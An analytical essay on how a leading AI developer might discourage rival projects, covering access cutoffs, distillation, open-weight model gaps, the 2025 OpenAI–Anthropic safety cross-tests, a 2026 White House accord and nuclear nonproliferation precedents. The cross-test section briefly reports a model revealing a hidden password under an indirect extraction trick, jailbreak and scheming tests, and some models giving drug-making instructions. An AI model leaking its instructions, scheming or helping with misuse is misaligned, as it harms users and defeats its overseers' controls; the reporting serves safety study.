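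Access to a stronger model won't satisfy everyone, even on perfect terms. Ilya Sutskever founded SSI to build a safe superintelligence, and using another company's wouldn't meet that goal. A government might want its own system, as it wants its own army, to avoid depending on others.

### Cutting off access

Developers have already withdrawn access from competitors and from whole countries. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking developers in China from using its models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI. Anthropic said it would still allow safety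 testing. That September, it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate.

Anthropic may have had good reasons each time. But a rival deciding whether to shut down its own project would notice that Windsurf lost access because of who might buy the company, rather than anything it had done with the model.

A supplier may also be unable to keep its promise, even if it wants to. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access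 to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon itself reportedly gave the report to the Trump administration, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and an investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from the shutdown. Still, a leader that shares its AI with rivals gives them a chance to find weaknesses and report them to the authorities.

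Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called "certain trusted partners" in a letter described by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other partners in the United States and abroad.

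The interruption to Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, which most customers could tolerate. A foreign developer that had closed its own project would worry more about the precedent. Fortune reported that Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. No contract with Anthropic could protect a Chinese or even a European company from another such order, so a credible offer of access would also need a promise from the American government.

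### Learning from the leader's answers

Access can also make a rival stronger, most directly through distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers. The rival doesn't need to know the stronger model's weights or how it was trained. The resulting model is usually worse than the original, but the rival avoids some of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

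In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had distilled Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with it. If Anthropic is right, these companies got some of the benefit of access without accepting any restriction in return.

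Distillation can also be so cheap that a holdout would hardly notice the expense. If each of those 16 million answers were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 32 billion tokens. At the current price of Mythos 5.2 output, that would cost about $1.3 million, excluding the questions and the training.

It isn't clear how much distillation contributes to the best Chinese models, which also depend on their developers' own research. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), in *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks distillation helps Chinese developers do well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. He believes closed models, whose weights stay private, keep an advantage in unfamiliar situations that benchmarks don't measure well. If so, distillation may bring a holdout closer to the leader on tests than in real use.

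A leader can make distillation harder by vetting its customers, limiting their usage and watching for suspicious patterns. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. But a rival may not want Anthropic to hold a month of its questions and code. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the monitoring on the customer's own computers, which could ease that concern.

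Stricter vetting also makes access less useful for co-option. The leader could best protect its model by sharing it with a few trusted defenders, as Anthropic did at first. But for access to replace rivals' own projects, the leader would have to let those rivals and all their customers use the model heavily, which would make distillation much harder to detect.

Sharing access also has a benefit for the leader. Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. If the leader's system attracts most of the paying customers, holdouts will have less money to train their next model, however much they learn from the leader's current one.

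### How long before anyone can download an equivalent

Access to a particular model is valuable only until a similar model is free. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The first public closed model to reach Kimi's score on an index of AI ability was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

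The gap in cybersecurity is probably longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the two best closed models. Some scores on the index come from only a few tests, so small differences may not mean much. Even so, about six months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, anyone could download a model that scored nearly as well.

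In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released during most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A leader might have somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes public, and a developer may have had an equally good one in private for some time. The leader could also prevent most distillation by keeping its aligned AI private, though it would then have less to offer its rivals. But even seven months is a short time to approach every serious developer, agree terms, satisfy governments and check that the dangerous training had stopped. The leader would also have to keep giving its partners newer models, because within months they could get one as good as the old one for free.

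### Released weights can't be bought back

If the leader bought Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. The leader could stop Moonshot from training a successor, but existing copies would still work, and their owners could copy them again at almost no cost. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban a user or switch the model off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that releasing a model's weights permanently removes these options.

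Paying people to delete their copies wouldn't work either. If 1,000 people had a copy, and each had an independent 99% chance of honestly deleting it, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. The leader also couldn't tell who had kept a backup.

An open-weight model's permanence makes it dangerous, but also appeals to honest customers. AISI notes that it gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. After what happened in June 2026, a company might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off, and the leading developer can't offer that without releasing its own weights.

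Large models need a lot of hardware, so a government could still try to control the chips that run them, but renting that hardware is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models. Companies that rent out computers could refuse suspicious customers, but they couldn't stop a state or a rich group with chips of its own.

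The leader therefore has to reach an open-weight developer before it releases a dangerous model, and can base its offer on the developer's reasons for publishing weights. In July Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further. A leader with spare computers could offer to host Moonshot's next model if Moonshot kept the weights private. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips and Beijing reversed the sale of Manus, so the leader would probably have to persuade both governments first.

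## Sharing safety methods: OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House accord

A developer that refuses both a buyout and access to the leader's AI may still want help making its own model safer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other some of this help by running their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August.

### The 2025 cross-tests

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with the four models that powered ChatGPT at the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore reflect the models' own behaviour, with weaker external safeguards than in ordinary use.

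One group of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model keeps to its original instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and then asked for it indirectly, such as by requesting a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models also did best, slightly ahead of o3, when users pushed against the instructions over a longer conversation. They still made some odd mistakes. In one exchange, Opus 4 identified the trick and planned to return an empty reply, but then revealed the password while explaining why.

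The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, without tools such as web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people or secretly works against them, and found it least often in o3 and Sonnet 4.

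Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and helping people do harm, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved best. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs.

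These results don't show which company's models were safer overall. OpenAI's testers wrote the longer conversations while attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to the others. Since the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, Claude's lead on that test was partly to be expected.

It is also hard to show that the exercise made any model safer. All six models tested were already public. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched in early August, was less sycophantic, hallucinated less and resisted misuse better. But it also said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, so it would probably have made most of these changes anyway. OpenAI advised Anthropic to give hallucinations specific attention, but any effect on later Claude models is hard to trace.

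OpenAI also thought that more standard testing software would make future exercises easier. Anthropic later released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Even developers unwilling to sign an agreement with Anthropic can use it.

### The agreement they did not complete

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had almost agreed to a more formal arrangement. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier that year, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each would have had access only to the other's commercially released models, and both promised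 not to keep the other's data.

Nobody has publicly explained why the deal failed. The companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to a summary of the reporting quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). The explanations in circulation are guesses by people outside the talks, including Ehsan, who writes for an investment site.

Ehsan suggests that the companies may have worried about exposing trade secrets or about distillation. The reported terms make both explanations less convincing, because customers can already query a released model within its usage limits, and the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. A company might still doubt that its competitor would honour that promise.

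Ehsan also suggests legal liability as an explanation. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar at a conference, said "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. That liability makes a warned company more likely to fix the problem, which is a good reason for the public to want such warnings, but it also discourages the company's lawyers from asking for one. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted much the same risk in 2025, however, so liability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

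Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have excluded unreleased models, so a rival's warning would have come only after customers had the model. A warning at that stage is useful when a model gives bad advice or helps criminals, but not when an AI is dangerous as soon as its developer switches it on.

### What a rival has to do with a shared method

Developers can share test results, training methods, incident reports and software tools. A rival can use test results to identify a problem and may be able to use training methods to fix it. Incident reports are often the easiest to use. If one company discloses that a supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet, others can check their own within days.

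A rival can benefit from shared safety methods only if it believes the danger is real. A developer that dismisses scheming as science fiction will probably ignore a test for it.

It also has to be willing to spend both time and money. If its closest competitor is three months behind, an extra month of testing uses up a third of its lead. A leader could pay for a rival's staff and computers, but can't easily compensate the rival for falling behind someone else.

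The rival then has to make the method work on its own system, and the cross-tests show why this can be difficult. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally its safest, but Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning switched on than off. The two companies also structure their models' instructions differently, so OpenAI had to leave out some of its usual tests.

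Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, has compared safety cooperation in AI to that between airlines. The comparison suggests that rivals may be willing to cooperate, but airlines mostly fly the same few types of aircraft, so when one finds a cracked part, the others know exactly where to look. AI developers each train their own models, so a warning from one may point to a different fault in another's models, or to none.

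Suppose a shared method would cut each of ten later developers' chance of failure from 10% to 2%. If all ten used it properly, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would drop from 65% to 18%. But suppose each developer has a 70% chance of believing in the danger, an 80% chance of then paying for the method and a 75% chance of then making it work. Only 42% would benefit on average, and the chance of at least one failure would still be about 50%. As with holdouts, the real chance could be higher if the developers that ignore the method are also the most reckless.

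### Methods that also raise ability

Some safety methods also make AI more capable or more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop this technique, which then helped turn language models into popular products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

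Reasoning is a more recent example. OpenAI concluded from the cross-tests that reasoning improves both ability and safety. A leader that taught a slower rival how to train reasoning models could therefore make the rival's AI both better behaved and closer to being dangerous.

Suppose the leading developer gives away a valuable technique that halves each developer's chance of failure, from 10% to 5%, but also helps twenty developers reach dangerous capability instead of ten. The chance of at least one failure then falls only from 65% to 64%.

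Test results, incident reports and advice on isolating a model during tests are safer to share, because they do little to make a model more capable. But a developer could train its model to pass a published test without making it safer in any other way, and a test for dangerous biological knowledge could show a malicious user what to look for. These risks are small enough to support Karnofsky's policy of publishing most such material and sharing dual-use methods selectively.

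### When better safety leads to a riskier release

A safety method can backfire even if it doesn't make AI systems more capable. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancels out some of the benefit. Similarly, an AI developer might respond to a partial safety improvement by releasing a system it would otherwise have withheld.

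Suppose a release is worth 1 to the developer, and the developer would count a catastrophe as a loss of 20. It will release the system if the risk of catastrophe is below 1/20, or 5%. If the release is also worth 1 to the whole world, but a catastrophe would be a loss of 200, the world would be better off with the release only if the risk is below 1/200, or 0.5%.

If the system has an 8% risk of causing a catastrophe, the developer will not release it. If the leader then shares a method that halves the risk to 4%, the developer will release the system. This leaves everyone worse off, because the world faces an expected loss of 8 in return for a benefit of 1.

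A more reckless developer would have released the system at an 8% risk anyway, so the same method halves the danger it poses. This is uncomfortable for a leader deciding whom to help, because a partial method does the most good when shared with the developers the leader trusts least. A much better method, which cut the risk to 0.4%, would be worth sharing with both developers.

The argument holds only if the cautious developer would keep waiting without the method. But that developer might discover a similar method itself, or lose patience as competitors release their systems. If most developers will release anyway, sharing partial improvements is probably better than withholding them.

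The leader could avoid much of the problem by sharing the method only with developers that accept a condition, such as not releasing any system until an independent tester puts its risk below a certain level. This requires a reliable way to measure the risk, which doesn't exist yet. It also requires competitors to agree on when to release their products, which competition law makes difficult.

### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

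In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to those systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For instance, if one company discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can warn the others before criminals start using it.

The Forum mostly keeps these exchanges among its members, so outsiders can't judge how much harm they have prevented. The agreement also covers only sharing information, and doesn't oblige a member to stop training a model if it learns that the model has a dangerous capability.

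Under American antitrust law, whether competitors may exchange information depends on what they exchange and how it affects competition. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that told each other their latest prices, even though they hadn't agreed to charge the same. AI companies would reveal very little about their prices or plans by describing a jailbreak to each other, but much more by sharing the dates they expect to finish their safety tests, since those dates suggest when their next models will go on sale.

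Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of colluding to hold back technology that protects the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American manufacturers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt and ended the arrangement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable.

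In the European case, the carmakers broke the law by agreeing to do less to protect the public than they could have done. AI developers that share tests to make their models safer are in a much stronger legal position. They would best prevent a premature release by also agreeing that nobody will release a model until it passes. But that condition is among the legally riskiest, because a court could see it as a limit on output, like the joint pause that Felstead considered.

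The companies seem to disagree about whether they need legal protection. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Lehane on the three companies' talks, which had been going on for several weeks. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Dario Amodei wanted one so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Both could be right, because sharing safety information and slowing down together are different activities.

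Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Claims Journal, the proposal was part of the annual defence bill by mid-September, but its chances of passing in 2026 were slim.

Companies could also abuse this cooperation. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other's models in a way that keeps out smaller competitors and does little for safety. The leader should therefore open its offer to small developers too, which would also reduce the number of holdouts.

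### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceX. President Trump, who had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" two weeks earlier, also signed it.

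The accord, which New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts at under 400 words, sets out four layers of control. Each company creates "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team then monitors the models, and an independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

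The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is close to assessing whether the systems are aligned, which nobody can yet do reliably for the most capable models. Auditors can more easily check whether a company followed its own procedures, and may end up doing mostly that.

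The accord set no deadlines at first. A government task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

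A company could meet all of these deadlines without changing how it trains its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. "Minimum internal standards" could differ greatly between Anthropic and SpaceX. Meetings between the companies and the task force could make these standards more alike, but a common standard is useful only if it is at least as strict as what the more careful companies already do.

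The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. A company that broke its promise would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. The president's anger could matter to a company that relies on government contracts, but only while he cares about the accord.

Even so, the accord has some value as a form of co-option. It got Musk's company, which isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, to accept outside audits in principle alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which he has publicly attacked. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Developers may find it easier to accept rules that one of them wrote. The public has less reason to welcome the accord, because the companies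 were largely setting the terms of their own supervision.

### Developers outside the accord

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Both are members of the Frontier Model Forum, which is also missing some large American developers. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the Forum and the accord. The accord does not include the developer of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, or smaller developers such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

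No Chinese developer signed the accord. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai can still read American companies' published papers and run tools such as Petri on their own models. They would have good reason to, since a misaligned AI would endanger them too. But they have not promised under the accord to use these methods, and its auditors will not inspect their models.

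## Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

Since the 1950s, governments have helped other countries, including potential rivals, use nuclear energy. In return, they usually ask for a promise not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors check whether the country is keeping it. Anthropic did not ask its Glasswing partners for a comparable promise.

The United States first tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons through secrecy. A 1946 law barred it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which nuclear powers would share civilian technology. The proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's purpose as reducing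 countries' incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. The IAEA helps members use nuclear technology and inspects civilian facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made this a formal exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament.

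The nuclear powers have not kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty very well. The Belfer Center (2025), a Harvard research institute, noted that China was expanding its arsenal and that the last American-Russian treaty on strategic weapons was about to expire. India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it discriminates in favour of countries that already had the bomb. A leading AI developer would hear the same complaint if it asked its rivals to stop while it carried on.

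Many countries also have a security guarantee, a promise by a nuclear-armed ally to defend them. According to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), Bleek and Lorber found support for the idea that these guarantees reduce a country's incentive to build its own weapons. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists treaties and American guarantees among the barriers that have kept the spread of nuclear weapons fairly limited, though it sees new reasons to doubt this will last. Guarantees matter because many governments that want a bomb are afraid of a rival, and a cheap reactor doesn't make them safer. Similarly, an AI developer that fears the leading developer might care more about having a say in what the aligned AI does than about permission to use it.

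### How India got its plutonium

According to the Nuclear Museum, Canada agreed in 1955 to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States agreed to supply heavy water for it under Atoms for Peace. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so India didn't need to import enriched fuel that a supplier could have cut off. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in July 1960 and made most of the plutonium for the device that India exploded on 18 May 1974.

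India had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, mentions this promise and a 1970 reminder in which the United States warned that it would not accept explosions as a peaceful use. India nevertheless called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The label was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the United States had itself experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and extracting gas.

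The condition was vague, like the one in OpenAI's charter, and the suppliers had no good way to enforce it. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor and the heavy water as weak. According to a cable, Canada's nuclear regulator concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

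The United States was also not watching India closely. The US Atomic Energy Commission's representative there became suspicious in the spring of 1973, but the test still surprised the US government. William Burr, who edited the archive's collection, cites an official review that found "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing a test and criticised the intelligence agencies for not following up leads.

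Suppliers became much stricter afterwards. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and several exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. From 1978, American law required buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

India kept its weapons programme and tested again in 1998. Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the inspection rule, so India gained access to the civilian nuclear trade without giving up its bombs. A developer considering an offer from the AI leader might conclude that it could refuse now and get most of the benefits later.

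### What North Korea froze and what it received

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The Clinton administration considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but in October 1994 it reached a deal with North Korea instead, the Agreed Framework.

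Under the deal, North Korea froze a small working reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the construction of two much larger reactors. The United States promised two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, with a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts. It also promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first light-water reactor was ready. With Japan and South Korea, it set up a consortium called KEDO to deliver the reactors and oil.

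IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which held for eight years. By April 2000, American-funded workers had sealed the small reactor's used fuel in containers. The fuel held enough plutonium for several bombs and was supposed to leave the country once key parts for the new reactors began to arrive. The parts never arrived, so the fuel stayed in North Korea.

The oil mostly arrived, though often late. By July 1999 KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tons, according to the GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditing agency. One consultant estimated that a full year's shipment covered 45% of North Korea's need for this kind of oil. But in 1998 the U.S. Senate heard that KEDO had delivered only 152,000 tons so far that year and, with debts of $47 million, could not buy much more. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2010) puts total American aid to the country since 1995 at over $1.2 billion,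 about 40% of it for energy.

The reactors were a $4.6 billion project, and South Korea had agreed to pay 70% of the cost, according to the Arms Control Association. KEDO had planned to finish the first one in 2003, but it didn't pour the concrete until August 2002. By then nobody expected the reactor to run before 2008.

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, which offers a second route to a bomb. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but the deal also committed North Korea to an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. KEDO stopped the oil shipments and, according to Brookings (2006), cut work on the reactors to a minimum in what it called an "invisible slowdown". In December North Korea said it would restart its frozen facilities, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. In January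 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. KEDO cancelled the reactors in May 2006, and North Korea tested its first bomb that October.

Each side can blame the other. North Korea had broken its word on enrichment, but the reactors were years late, and President George W. Bush had put the country in his "axis of evil". Some American officials also wanted to leave the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022) recounts that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for".

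The deal still gained valuable time. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador who helped negotiate it, estimated that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. He had an interest in defending the deal, but the two unfinished reactors would have made far more plutonium than the small one.

Ending the oil shipments was probably a mistake. The enrichment programme was still at an early stage, but North Korea could quickly extract plutonium from its stored fuel. By punishing North Korea for enrichment, the United States gave up the freeze on its plutonium programme. An AI leader could face the same choice if a partner kept its largest data centre idle, as agreed, but turned out to be training a smaller model in secret.

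North Korea had kept its reactor and used fuel, and the United States was withholding the most important reactor parts until North Korea allowed full inspections. These precautions made sense for two governments that distrusted each other, but they made the deal easy to abandon. A rival AI developer that pauses its project while keeping its staff, chips and model weights could restart just as quickly.

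### Does nuclear help spread nuclear weapons?

Two cases can't show whether sharing civilian technology usually backfires. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists, and he concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

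It is hard to tell whether civilian nuclear help leads countries to seek weapons, because a government that feels threatened may seek foreign help when it already wants a bomb. Suppliers may also favour allies in dangerous regions. Fuhrmann's case studies of India and Pakistan show that civilian help can contribute to a weapons programme, but not how often it does. His data also count agreements, some of which never led to any actual help.

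Help from the IAEA tests the treaty's bargain more directly, because the agency gives it under the same system that requires restraint. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the agency's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, and found that countries receiving aid related to making and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. This finding is awkward for the agency, but the same problem of cause and effect remains, since a government planning a bomb has good reason to request such projects.

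*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines power reactors rather than assistance. Its 6,198 observations record whether a country had a power reactor in a given year from 1954 to 2000, and whether the country began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. The table shows the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme.

| Definition of an energy programme | With a programme | Without one |
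|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The broader definition makes energy programmes look dangerous, but these percentages correspond to only about four weapons programmes in countries with reactors and eleven in countries without. If Miller had classified one of the four differently, the 0.51% would have fallen to 0.38%. One of the four is Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began.

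Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which accounted for other differences between countries, such as wealth, industry and military rivalries. In seven of them, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine effects was statistically significant. In one of the two exceptions, a country with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. Having a substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

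He also compared the 17 countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. Four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify, because KEDO briefly had reactors under construction there. Counting it among the countries with energy programmes raises their success rate from 44% to 50% and lowers the rate for the others from 37.5% to about 29%.

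Miller's results count against a large effect, but they cover too few cases to rule out a moderate one. They also don't directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS. It is quite possible that training and research equipment help a country towards a bomb, while a power station that depends on imported fuel does not.

### How the offer gives suppliers leverage

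Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and the country easier to punish. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors 15% of the time, compared with 52% for countries without them. But they overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors far more often, so their assessments of those countries were not much more accurate overall. Countries with reactors faced American sanctions in 29% of the years they pursued weapons, compared with 9% for countries without.

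Sanctions hurt more when a country depends on foreign fuel. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for this type of reactor.

In 1977, the United States demanded changes to Taiwan's nuclear programme. At a meeting on how to respond, most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept, because they expected reactors to supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme around the same time, after the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear supplies. Both governments also feared losing American military protection, which may have mattered more.

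A supplier can also create opponents of the bomb inside the country it supplies. Japan's nuclear industry wants to keep its foreign trade, and after North Korea's 2006 test its officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation can often hamper a developing country's ability to build a bomb.

An AI leader could gain similar leverage over a rival that depended on its system, unless the rival kept a research team in reserve. Taiwan was in a weaker position because it had few other suppliers and relied on the United States for its defence.

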